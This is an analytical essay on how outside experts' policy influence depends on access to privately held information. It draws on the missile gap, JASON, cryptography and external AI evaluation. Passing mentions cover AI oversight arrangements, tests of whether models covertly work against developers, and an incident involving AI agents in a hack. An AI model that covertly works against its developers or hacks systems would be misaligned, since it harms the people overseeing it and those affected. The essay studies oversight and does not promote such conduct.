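# How outside experts' policy influence depends on access to privately held capability information

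## What outside experts are not shown, and what counts as influence

Governments deciding what to do about a new technology usually ask specialists for advice. Many of these advisers work at universities, research institutes or small non-profit groups, and many have not seen the most important facts because a state agency or a company keeps them private. Civilian nuclear strategists faced this problem in the 1950s. Cryptographers and biosecurity advisers have faced it since, and researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) from outside the AI companies face it now.

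Events in early December 2026 allow a comparison between an adviser with access to private capability information and one without. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects and breaks codes, announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, but it did not describe them. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, answered journalists' questions about the threat. His agency had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that he said the discovery was new and valid, concerned algorithms in current use, and posed no immediate threat. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms.

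The American cryptographer Bruce Schneier took up the same question that day, working only from public documents. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was at first surprised that the NSA advised a quick move to "post-quantum" algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, because they are newer and less studied and he expected them to be more vulnerable to attack by AI. Then he read a second NSA document, which told operators what to look for in their systems, and inferred from its list that someone had weakened elliptic-curve cryptography, which is widely used on the web. He later added that a reliable source had confirmed a break in one common curve, but that he did not know the details "(and they matter)".

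Both men thought the matter was serious but no cause for panic. But Whitehouse could vouch for the discovery, while Schneier had only the wording of a checklist and one unnamed source to go on. An official who asked Schneier which systems to replace first would have got an informed guess, with no way to tell how good it was.

A second comparison from the same week holds the experts constant. On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers could read it, and they judged it impractical. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), however, mixed messages from government and industry left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how severe a threat the unpublished discoveries posed.

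### Five kinds of private information

Private capability information means unpublished facts, held by a state agency or company, about what a technology can do or has done. The five kinds are test results, unreleased systems, methods, incident records and intelligence about rivals.

Outsiders ask for test results more often than any other kind of information. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, saw some when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence that includes results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research, and five passages that readers of the public version could not see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows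 whether the company softened or withheld bad findings.

Outside experts may not know that there is an unreleased system to ask about. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had found the encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Companies also use such models in their own work, a practice called internal deployment. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. Test scores alone would not describe such a system. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) asks developers for information on a model's capabilities, internal uses, safeguards and governance.

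Methods are how someone built a system or got a result. In the encryption case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses but are not publishing how they found them, because a hostile reader could use the method to repeat the work. A cryptographer would also need the method to judge whether the same technique threatens other algorithms. Training data raises a similar difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers usually limit what they reveal about it, and that filtering it can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, for instance about biological threats. A researcher who does not know what the developer filtered out will find it hard to tell whether a model lacks such knowledge or is declining to share it.

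Incident records are the logs and internal reports that remain after something has gone wrong. One example is the record of a hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. METR conducted a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests of the finished model could not have caught the incident because it arose much earlier in development.

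Intelligence about rivals covers what a competitor or an adversary can do. For the nuclear strategists, this mainly meant the number of Soviet long-range missiles. AI companies collect similar information, though less formally. *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes some of them as "pretty good" at tracking rumours about competitors. Such information is especially powerful in policy arguments because an official who believes that a rival is about to pull ahead may discount every other consideration. An outside expert who cannot see the evidence for that belief is badly placed to dispute it.

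Other classifications are possible. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), which deals with lawsuits, lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI developers and the people who request evidence from them, including computing power and technical infrastructure. These are resources rather than facts, but they matter because someone with every relevant document may still lack the computing power to check what is in it.

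### The four groups of advisers

An outside expert here is a specialist who advises on policy but does not work for the body that holds the capability information. An insider has the information because they work for that body. Four groups of outside experts have faced limited access in different forms.

The nuclear strategists were civilian analysts who advised the United States on nuclear weapons from the late 1940s on. Many worked at RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. They needed to know how many missiles the Soviet Union had and how well American bombers would survive an attack. The armed services and the intelligence agencies held that information and let some strategists see part of it.

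Cryptographers design codes and try to break them, and those outside government work mostly at universities and technology companies. For decades, the information they lacked was held by signals-intelligence agencies such as the NSA, which do not reveal which codes they can read. AI companies now hold some of it too. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) observes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses that AI companies reported.

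Biosecurity advisers, mostly life scientists, physicians and policy specialists, advise on biological weapons and on research that could make a disease agent more dangerous. The information they need is spread across different bodies, which may include government defence laboratories, foreign weapons programmes and university teams with unpublished manuscripts.

External AI safety researchers work at universities and at non-profit or private groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers. AI companies hold nearly everything these researchers need, from training records to the models themselves. The researchers' access ranges from a model's outputs alone to its full internal workings. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026)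 find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that when companies do admit evaluators, they often give them limited access and information and little time.

Access to private information is a matter of degree. The Redwood Research essay estimates that working as a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an external researcher and the company's chief executive. Employees do not learn everything, because companies restrict some information internally. The essay's author, an outsider, hears a fair amount from staff who want to keep him well informed without betraying their employer's trust. The estimate is his alone, and he is unusually well connected. Rumour is also a poor basis for policy advice because an official can neither check nor cite it.

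### State secrets and company secrets

Classified information belongs to the state, which also makes the policy decisions. In the nuclear age, a president could read estimates that a professor could not. If the professor argued from the wrong numbers, someone in the government could notice.

With AI, officials may know as little as outside experts. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that policymakers sometimes lack the evidence they need to make an informed decision. New rules would bind the same developers that hold this information, so a company that expects a bad test result to lead to a strict rule has a reason to be selective about which results it shows and to whom.

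The law can make this worse. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a regulator must establish that a law covers a system before it can demand information, but to establish that, it needs facts such as the system's capabilities and the computing power used in training. A product on public sale gives a regulator some outward signs of these, while a model that never leaves the company gives none. Recent state laws in California and New York reduce the problem somewhat by requiring large developers to submit confidential risk summaries.

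Outside experts depend on the company's goodwill. One specialist quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that companies give access voluntarily and "you have to stay on their good side". He gave the same reason for short testing windows and restricted access.

The contrast has limits, because states also have a stake in the information they hold. An air force may control the estimates that justify its budget, and a codebreaking agency can gain from keeping a weakness secret. Company secrecy is also not always self-serving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains the company's policy by citing both information that could help malicious actors and information that is commercially sensitive, and Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential.

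The encryption affair also involved both forms of secrecy. The companies made the discoveries, told the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA has since halted the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any further work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. Under such rules, an outside cryptographer would need the consent of both the company and the state.

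### The terms on which experts get in

An access arrangement is the set of rules for what private information outside experts see, how long they can see it, who chooses them, and what they may publish. Governments and companies have set these rules differently.

A security clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, such as "secret" or "top secret". Some of that information is held in compartments, each of which requires its own permission in addition to the clearance. The photographs from the first American spy satellites were in one. An adviser with a top secret clearance could therefore be as unaware of a decisive fact as someone with no clearance, and might not realize that anything was missing.

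Editorial control is the information holder's power to cut or change what an outside expert publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes it unusually openly. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. A policymaker who reads the assessment therefore sees METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, and has to decide how far to trust METR.

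An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems or staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) calls for access "comparable to an employee's", so that evaluators can observe a model during training and question the people who build it. The same announcement says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Actual terms vary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other groups but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised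 in September.

### Influence and its traces

Access does little for policy if nobody acts on what the expert finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions. Influence therefore needs to be measured separately from access, and it helps to break it into steps that an observer can check.

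The lowest level of influence is being consulted. Committee lists, hearing transcripts and visitor logs often record it, but they prove only that someone listened to the expert or wanted to appear to. The next level is changing the question officials ask. They may begin by asking whether a finished AI model is safe to release and come to ask what the model did in training and inside the company. That change will appear in their instructions for the next study. The highest level is changing the decision, so that the government does something it would not otherwise have done. An expert can skip a level, since a published argument may change the question even if nobody consulted its author.

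The words "would otherwise not have done" make influence hard to establish, because nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the advice. Officials often choose advisers who already agree with them. They may credit an expert to give a decision more authority, or hide the expert's part to keep the credit for themselves. When the subject is secret, the records that would settle the question may stay closed for decades, and until then researchers must rely on memoirs by people with reputations to protect.

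OpenAI's November agreements illustrate the difficulty, although a company made the decision, not a government. Outside groups, including METR in January 2025, had long argued that testing only the finished model was not enough. The agreements let outsiders examine training and internal use, as those groups had advised. But the agreements also followed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's public commitment to embed evaluators, Altman's own pledge, and the White House Accord, in which AI companies promised the US government that they would work with independent evaluators. Any of these might explain the decision. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI itself presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord.

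The dates of decisions help narrow the possibilities, since advice that arrived after a decision cannot have caused it. Officials' stated reasons also help, with allowance for their motives. The NSA's announcement of 2 December provides both kinds of evidence. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and that officials pointed to the AI companies' disclosures. That is good evidence that insiders' information changed the timing. Outside experts also contributed, since academic cryptographers had helped design the post-quantum algorithms in open competition and had urged governments for years to adopt them. Governments also responded differently to the information. Britain's cyber agency heard of the same discovery but, Martin reports, kept its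 existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030.

The most telling evidence comes from experts who take a position in public and then change it after seeing the private information, because the information evidently affected their advice. If officials rejected an expert's advice before the change and accepted it afterwards, access probably affected the expert's influence too. But the officials may have learned the new facts from another source at the same time, so a reversal is stronger evidence when the record also shows who briefed them and when.

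## How decision-makers weigh advice from people who have not seen the data

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam, in 1971. In December 1968 he was still a trusted RAND analyst with high security clearances, and he had just led a study of the options in Vietnam for Henry Kissinger, the incoming president's national security adviser. Kissinger had read top secret papers for years as a consultant, but he was about to receive perhaps fifteen or twenty clearances above that level. In his 2002 memoir, *Secrets*, Ellsberg recounts that when they met to discuss the study, he warned Kissinger about how the new clearances would affect him.

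At first the new information would exhilarate him. Almost at once he would also feel like a fool for having criticised presidents' decisions for years without knowing what they knew. That feeling would last about two weeks. Then he would forget that he had ever lacked the information, notice only that other people lacked it, and think them fools. He would need two or three years to learn that the information left out a great deal, was often inaccurate, and could mislead him as badly as a newspaper could.

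Ellsberg warned Kissinger that, for a time, he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without the clearances. He would listen and wonder, "What would this man be telling me if he knew what I know?" Ellsberg said that people find this exercise so tortuous that they give it up and stop listening. He also warned that because Kissinger would have to lie about what he knew, he would come to treat people without clearances as people to manipulate.

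Ellsberg published this speech 34 years later, when he was a famous opponent of secrecy, and he may have improved the wording over time. It is also one man's testimony, although he says he had seen the effect in his superiors, his colleagues and himself. The same chapter offers firmer evidence that secret information is often wrong. Presidents usually put a question only to the agency responsible for the subject, but Ellsberg drafted a set of questions that Kissinger sent to many agencies to answer separately. The replies, which ran to more than 500 pages, were sharply divided. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military command in Vietnam and the embassy in Saigon were consistently optimistic, while the CIA, civilian analysts at the Pentagon and the State Department's intelligence branch saw no progress in winning control of the countryside. Both groups worked inside the government, so at least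 one was badly wrong despite its access.

Ellsberg had not known everything either, despite his own clearances. Kissinger had argued for a "decent interval" between an American departure and a communist takeover, and Ellsberg's circle assumed that Nixon, the new president, agreed. According to Ellsberg, Nixon never accepted that outcome and had almost certainly told Kissinger so.

### A worked example

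Bayes' rule is the standard method for revising a probability in light of new evidence. In simple cases, it gives an exact answer to the question that Ellsberg thought people stop asking.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a new technology is dangerous, and will restrict it if that probability rises above 0.5. An outside expert, who is right 80% of the time, warns that it is dangerous. Of 1,000 such technologies, 300 would be dangerous and 700 harmless. The expert would give warnings for 240 of the dangerous ones and 140 of the harmless ones. Since 240 of the 380 warnings would be correct, a warning raises the probability of danger to 0.63, and the official would restrict the technology on this advice alone.

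An insider, whose data is right 95% of the time, then reports that the technology is safe. Among the 380 technologies that drew a warning, an honest insider would call 12 of the dangerous ones and 133 of the harmless ones safe. The probability of danger falls to 12 out of 145, or 0.08, so the official does nothing. The outside expert would have to be right about 98% of the time, more often than the insider, to reverse that decision.

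But the insider may not be honest. Let q be the probability that an insider whose data indicates danger reports "safe". The table shows what the official should believe when the outside expert has warned of danger and the insider has reported "safe".

| Probability that the insider hides bad news (q) | Dangerous technologies | Harmless technologies | Probability of danger | Does the official act? |
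|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 133 | 0.08 | No |
| 0.3 | 80 | 135 | 0.37 | No |
| 0.5 | 126 | 137 | 0.48 | No |
| 0.6 | 149 | 137 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 1 | 240 | 140 | 0.63 | Yes |

The decision changes where the two groups are equal in size, which happens when 12 + 228q = 133 + 7q, or q is about 0.55. Below that value, neither a warning nor reassurance from the outside expert can change the decision. If the insider reports danger, the probability of danger is 0.89, and it is still 0.67 if the outside expert disagrees, so the official acts in both cases. The outside expert's advice is neutralised, meaning that the official would make the same choice whatever the expert said. Above 0.55, the insider's report of "safe" is such weak evidence that the outside expert's warning can change the decision again.

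The threshold is high enough that, on these numbers, an official who knows that the insider hides half of all bad news should still disregard a competent outsider's warning. In practice, the official must act on an estimate of q, which may be wrong. If the insider hides 80% of bad news and the official trusts the insider completely, 81% of dangerous technologies will escape restriction. If the official knew the true figure and therefore heeded the outsider's warnings, only 16% would escape, though there would be more false alarms.

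If an independent expert sees the insider's data and reports it truthfully, the insider's willingness to hide bad news no longer matters. When the outside expert has warned of danger and the data also indicates danger, the probability that the technology is dangerous rises to 0.97. If the data instead indicates safety, the probability falls to 0.08, and an expert who issued the warning before seeing the data should withdraw it. With q at 0.5, access reduces the number of dangerous technologies that escape restriction from about 158 in 300 to 15, but it raises the number of false alarms among the 700 harmless technologies from about 18 to 35.

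Giving one expert access to the data does not give the others any influence. Once the official has a trustworthy report of the data, advice from experts who have not seen it again has no effect, this time for a good reason. If the insider can cut the independent expert's report, q returns in another form, which is one reason evaluators and AI companies argue over publication rights.

The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth, meaning that among dangerous technologies, and separately among harmless ones, the outside expert is no more likely to err when the insider's data is wrong than when it is right. An outside expert who works mainly from the insider's published summaries breaks this assumption, because an error in the summaries will mislead both. The official would then count some of the same evidence twice.

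The result also depends on the official's threshold for acting and the accuracy of the insider's data. If a missed danger would be catastrophic and the official would act on a 0.2 probability of danger, the warning can change the decision once q exceeds about 0.09. If Ellsberg was right that secret information is often inaccurate, 95% may be far too high an estimate of the data's accuracy. An honest insider whose data was right less than about 63% of the time could not cancel the outside expert's warning.

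### Statements that nobody can verify

The example treats q as a fixed number, but an insider with something at stake chooses what to report, and the official knows it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this choice for cheap talk, economists' term for statements that carry no direct penalty and that the listener cannot verify. It shows that the better-informed party reports only a broad range within which the truth lies. The reports are more informative when the two parties' preferences are closer.

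Suppose an official relies on a company to report a risk that is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. The official wants rules exactly as strict as the risk requires, while the company wants them 10 points milder. The official cannot believe an exact figure, because the company would gain by understating it, and if the official added 10 to compensate, the company would subtract more. The company can still credibly report a risk below 70 as "low" and one above 70 as "high", and the official responds with rules set at the midpoint of each range, 35 or 85. At a risk of 70 the company wants rules of 60, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to move the boundary. A risk of 65 therefore gets rules designed for 35, even though the company correctly reported it as "low". If the company wanted rules 25 or more points milder, the official could not learn anything even from a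 report of "low" or "high".

The result requires that the listener cannot check what is said and that the two sides' interests partly overlap. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk*, parties can reveal everything when their interests are identical and reveal nothing when their interests are directly opposed. Most statements by AI companies fall between cheap talk and proof, since a company caught lying may face lawsuits and lose the trust of its staff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats costless lying and the impossibility of lying as the two ends of a continuum.

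An official learns little when an outside expert recommends strict rules if the official believes the expert would recommend them whatever the facts. This gives outside experts a reason to show their evidence, or to say in advance what finding would change their minds.

### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) considers verifiable claims, using the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may say as little as he likes but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller foresees this reasoning and discloses the true number.

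Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently reached the same conclusion and named a regulated firm facing a regulator as one application. In his model, the decision-maker assumes that the other party would withhold information only if it were very unfavourable, so the other party does best by disclosing everything. On this reasoning, officials would hardly need outside experts to obtain test results, because they could treat any missing result as bad and wait for the company to produce it.

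The conclusion holds only under demanding conditions. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, lists two: the holder always has the information and the audience knows it, and disclosure costs nothing. Grossman adds that someone must be able to verify the claim cheaply. A doctor can prove where he trained, for example, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world". For Milgrom, the decision-maker must also be able to detect that something is missing, so an official who has never heard of an unreleased model has no way to suspect that information about it is being withheld.

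Disclosing private capability information often has a downside. Publishing a method for breaking encryption would help attackers, so a responsible company and an evasive one may both keep quiet. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that government secrecy protects intelligence sources and methods and lets advisers speak more candidly to those in power. An official who accepts such a reason for secrecy can infer little from silence.

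In the example of the 1,000 technologies, suppose the company withholds every bad result and publishes every good one. Silence then raises the probability of danger from 0.3 to 0.89, and the official acts. If the company also withholds half of its good results because of security concerns, silence raises the probability to only 0.44. The official stops acting on silence alone once the company withholds more than about 38% of its good results. If the company withholds everything, the probability stays at 0.3.

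In that last case, where the company provides no information, an outside expert's warning still raises the probability to 0.63 and changes the decision. The warning is neutralised if an insider privately reassures the official and the official trusts that assurance, but secrecy alone does not have this effect.

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, a survey experiment, found that people disliked secrecy in general but accepted it more readily when the government said it was protecting sensitive information than when the purpose was to avoid criticism at home. The experiment concerned diplomacy, but companies and agencies have the same incentive to cite security when they explain a redaction, whether or not security is the real reason.

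Officials can be wrong to assume that anyone who withholds information has something to hide. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, cite research on restaurants in which those with the highest hygiene ratings did not disclose them, while somewhat lower-rated restaurants did so to stand out from those below them.

Someone with private information can mislead a listener who has limited time, even without lying. Milgrom found that when a buyer can take in only a few of the available facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer therefore assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst item reported. An official at a half-hour company briefing is in a similar position, but may not know how many results the company had to choose from.

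### The right to decide and control over the decision

An official with no time to weigh competing reports may approve what the better-informed party proposes. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a superior who has learned enough about the options chooses among them, but otherwise approves the subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse.

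Suppose an official must sign every decision but knows enough to judge only 20% of them, while the company knows enough to make a proposal 90% of the time, and the two would prefer the same option in half of all cases. Out of 100 decisions, the official makes 20 independently and approves the company's proposal in 72. In the remaining eight, neither side knows enough, and nothing happens. In 36 of the 72 approvals, an informed official would have preferred a different option.

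Rubber-stamping is reasonable only if the two parties' interests overlap enough and an uninformed guess could turn out badly. An official who thought the company's preferred option was usually harmful would do better to refuse everything. Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI policy imperfectly, because it describes organisations in which the subordinate needs permission. Where no law requires approval before a company trains or deploys an AI model, the company holds formal authority as well.

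An outside expert with access can shift real authority back to the official by raising the share of decisions that the official understands. This works best with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the recipient can verify at once. Soft information can't be verified, so it is only a suggestion. If an expert returns from a company with test results that the official's staff can check, the official has grounds for making a choice, whereas the message "I am worried" gives the official something to approve or reject.

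The model also gives a reason not to give officials too much information. A subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate, and may tell the superior less if their aims differ widely. Similarly, a company that expects officials to use every bad result against it may run fewer tests. Mandatory access would then let officials see more of the company's data, but the data would be poorer. The more the company needs the tests for its own purposes, the less serious this problem is.

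### Four ways advice is neutralised

In the process Ellsberg described, called discounting, the official hears the advice but gives it little weight because the expert has not seen the data. The worked example shows that this can be correct, but people may overdo it. In experiments on US foreign policy, *The Secrecy Heuristic* found that participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations. They also rated a document higher in quality when it was labelled secret, and thought better of other people's decisions when those were based on secret information. In their New York Times article, *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers stress that the information was otherwise identical. An official with this bias will treat poor data as if it were right 95% of the time, and will dismiss warnings that deserved consideration.

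Not all decision-makers favor advisers who have access to secret information. In *The Utility of Secret Intelligence in Secret-Intelligence Resistant Political and Bureaucratic Cultures*, Parsons describes managers without clearances who doubt that secrets are worth much. In these managers' offices, an analyst with secret intelligence may struggle for attention.

In selective release, the holder shares true information but chooses which parts. In 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate cited Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes as proof that Saddam Hussein was rebuilding his nuclear programme. Analysts at the Department of Energy, who had the relevant expertise, disagreed. The Strategist's *Speaking truth to power* recounts that their dissent appeared in a footnote, which was left out of both the summary for Congress and the declassified public version. An outside expert who doubted the claim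 would not have learned from the public version that the government's own specialists doubted it too. Selective release can also win public support. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two survey experiments that remarks by unnamed officials can increase support for military action by leading people to infer that it will succeed.

In other cases, the holder of the information states a conclusion but shares none of the evidence. An outside expert cannot find the mistake in an argument whose premises are secret, and an official who repeats "if you had seen what I have seen" may be sincere. The questions that Ellsberg drafted for Kissinger offered a partial solution, because agencies that could challenge one another's claims answered them separately, without making any secrets public. This method requires at least two bodies that have access to the information and different interests.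 A government often has them, but a single AI company may not.

Information can also arrive after the decision. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to approve what they receive, because they have no time left to investigate. Urgency has the same effect. The estimates that dispelled belief in the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, came only after a presidential election in which it had been an issue. According to an article published by the CIA, a 1992 amendment to the National Security Act requires US intelligence agencies' analysis to be "timely" as well as objective and independent of political considerations. The requirement does not apply to a company reporting on its own technology.

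## Security clearances: RAND, the missile gap and JASON

The RAND analysts who believed in the missile gap had security clearances but still misjudged the size of the Soviet missile force. JASON, a group of university scientists that began work in 1960, has also held clearances, and its reports have helped end weapons programmes and support a treaty. The two groups differed mainly in who paid for their work and how many agencies would show them documents.

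### What a clearance allows

A professor cannot apply for an American security clearance alone. An agency or contractor that needs someone for secret work has to sponsor them. Investigators then look into the applicant's past and talk to people who know them, looking for debts, foreign ties or anything else that might make the applicant disloyal or open to blackmail.

Passing these checks makes a person eligible to see secrets. To see a particular document, they must also need it for official work, and whoever holds the document judges whether they do. This "need to know" rule limits the damage that one spy can cause. It also tends to confine experts to the question an agency has set them, because those who suspect it is the wrong question will find it hard to show that they need papers about a different one.

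Compartments, such as the one for satellite photographs, restrict access further, and even high officials may not have access to them. In Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, Ellsberg says that no single person knows what all the clearances are, "definitely not the president". In 1961, Ellsberg saw the military's forecast that an American nuclear attack would kill about 600 million people, which President Kennedy had not known.

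People with clearances sign an agreement not to disclose what they learn, and the standard American form binds them even after their access ends.

The government can revoke a clearance, as it did with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer in 1954. Since 1960 contractors' employees have generally been able to ask for a hearing before a clearance is revoked, but the Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to one. An agency that no longer wants an adviser rarely has to revoke the clearance. It can let the adviser's contract lapse, which also ends the adviser's need to know.

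### RAND and the missile gap

Ellsberg joined RAND in the late 1950s. He later told The Real News Network that his colleagues took it for granted that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets had launched the first one. Such missiles could destroy American bombers at their bases, and the United States did not yet have any, so the analysts assumed that Soviet leaders would hurry to build a large force. President Eisenhower, who had seen the results of secret U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union, did not accept this, but Ellsberg said people at RAND regarded him as a "doddering old man" who played golf all day.

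The Air Force paid for much of RAND's work and estimated more Soviet missiles than any other service did. According to Ellsberg, it considered the Army's and Navy's low estimates almost treasonable.

None of the services had counted any missiles in the field. In their joint estimate of August 1960, published in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, the intelligence agencies admitted that they could not positively identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range and had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were building missiles. They therefore reasoned from Soviet strategy and industrial practice, much as the RAND analysts did. They also calculated how many missiles an attack on the American bomber bases would take, but the answer varied too much with the assumptions for them to rely on it. They eventually drew up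 three hypothetical Soviet programmes, and each agency picked the one it found most plausible.

The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961) give the numbers these programmes implied for mid-1961. The table compares them with the September 1961 estimate, which drew on new evidence.

| Date of estimate | Whose estimate | Soviet launchers in 1961 | Soviet launchers in mid-1963 |
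|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force dissent | about 50 | about 250 |

The official estimate of Soviet launchers fell in stages. In June 1961 it was 50 to 100. Early in September the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, told the White House that this was "probably too high". Cabell (1961), in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61*, added that estimates within the intelligence community still ranged from "a few" to 125.

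The joint estimate of 21 September, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number at 10 to 25. Censors have removed most references to the sources, but the agencies reported their first positive identification of launch complexes in the field. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put missiles. Many suspected sites turned out to be empty. The agencies relied on this evidence rather than on reasoning about how many missiles a rational attacker would want, and concluded that Soviet leaders had found their first long-range missile too cumbersome and were building only a few while they worked on a better one.

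Reading this estimate required access to its own codeword as well as top secret clearance. A brief summary was planned for a more general paper due in December, so a RAND analyst without the codeword might have kept using the old figures for months. Ellsberg had begun to advise the government directly. According to a review of his book *The Doomsday Machine* in the New York Review of Books, he learned that September that only four Soviet missiles were ready to fire, all at Plesetsk in the north. The estimate also allowed for a force of only a few launchers, but it gave 10 as the lower limit.

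RAND analysts' lack of access to the satellite compartment explains why they could go on believing in the gap after the photographs had disproved it, but not why they had been so confident before. In August 1960 Army intelligence had the same thin evidence as everyone else and drew a better conclusion from it. Its chief argued that the failure to find launch sites was evidence of a small force, and that dismissing this evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". An outside analyst could have made that argument without any satellite photographs if he had known how hard the agencies had searched.

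Not everybody with full access was persuaded. The head of Air Force intelligence took part in the September estimate but still put the Soviet force at about 50, because the missile had been available early and had performed well in tests. The Air Force was asking for a large missile force of its own, which may have influenced him.

RAND's dependence on the Air Force also made it less useful as a second opinion, because the two relied on some of the same assumptions. Some of RAND's advice was still sound after the estimates of Soviet missile numbers were corrected, since protecting bombers on the ground made sense against a small missile force as well as a large one. But according to the September estimate, Soviet missiles posed "only a limited threat" to American nuclear forces, so protecting the bombers was less urgent than RAND had thought.

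Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly disclosed American superiority in a speech that October. The United States nevertheless went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles.

### JASON's terms

JASON began when physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that defence contractors were earning more from the physicists' summer consulting than the physicists were, and proposed to set up their own firm. According to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington*, the Pentagon's head of research, Herbert York, quickly approved $250,000. Charles Townes, who later won a Nobel Prize for his part in inventing the laser, persuaded the group to work through a non-profit institute instead. He also recruited senior advisers, about three-quarters of them known hawks, so that opponents could not easily discredit the younger scientists for their politics.

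JASON began with about 20 physicists. Finkbeiner (2011), in *JASON past, present, and future*, describes how the group came to operate. Members choose new members and may stay as long as they like unless the group's leaders ask them to go. All have top secret clearances. Most keep their university posts and spend six weeks of the summer in La Jolla, California, answering questions from five to ten government agencies. In 2004 they earned $850 a day, perhaps a tenth of what industry would have paid. They give technical answers and decline to recommend policy.

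In JASON's early years, members received classified briefings each spring and then decided what to study. Agencies now bring the questions. JASON can negotiate the wording and insists that questions be specific and answerable, but agencies don't have to ask about things they would rather not know.

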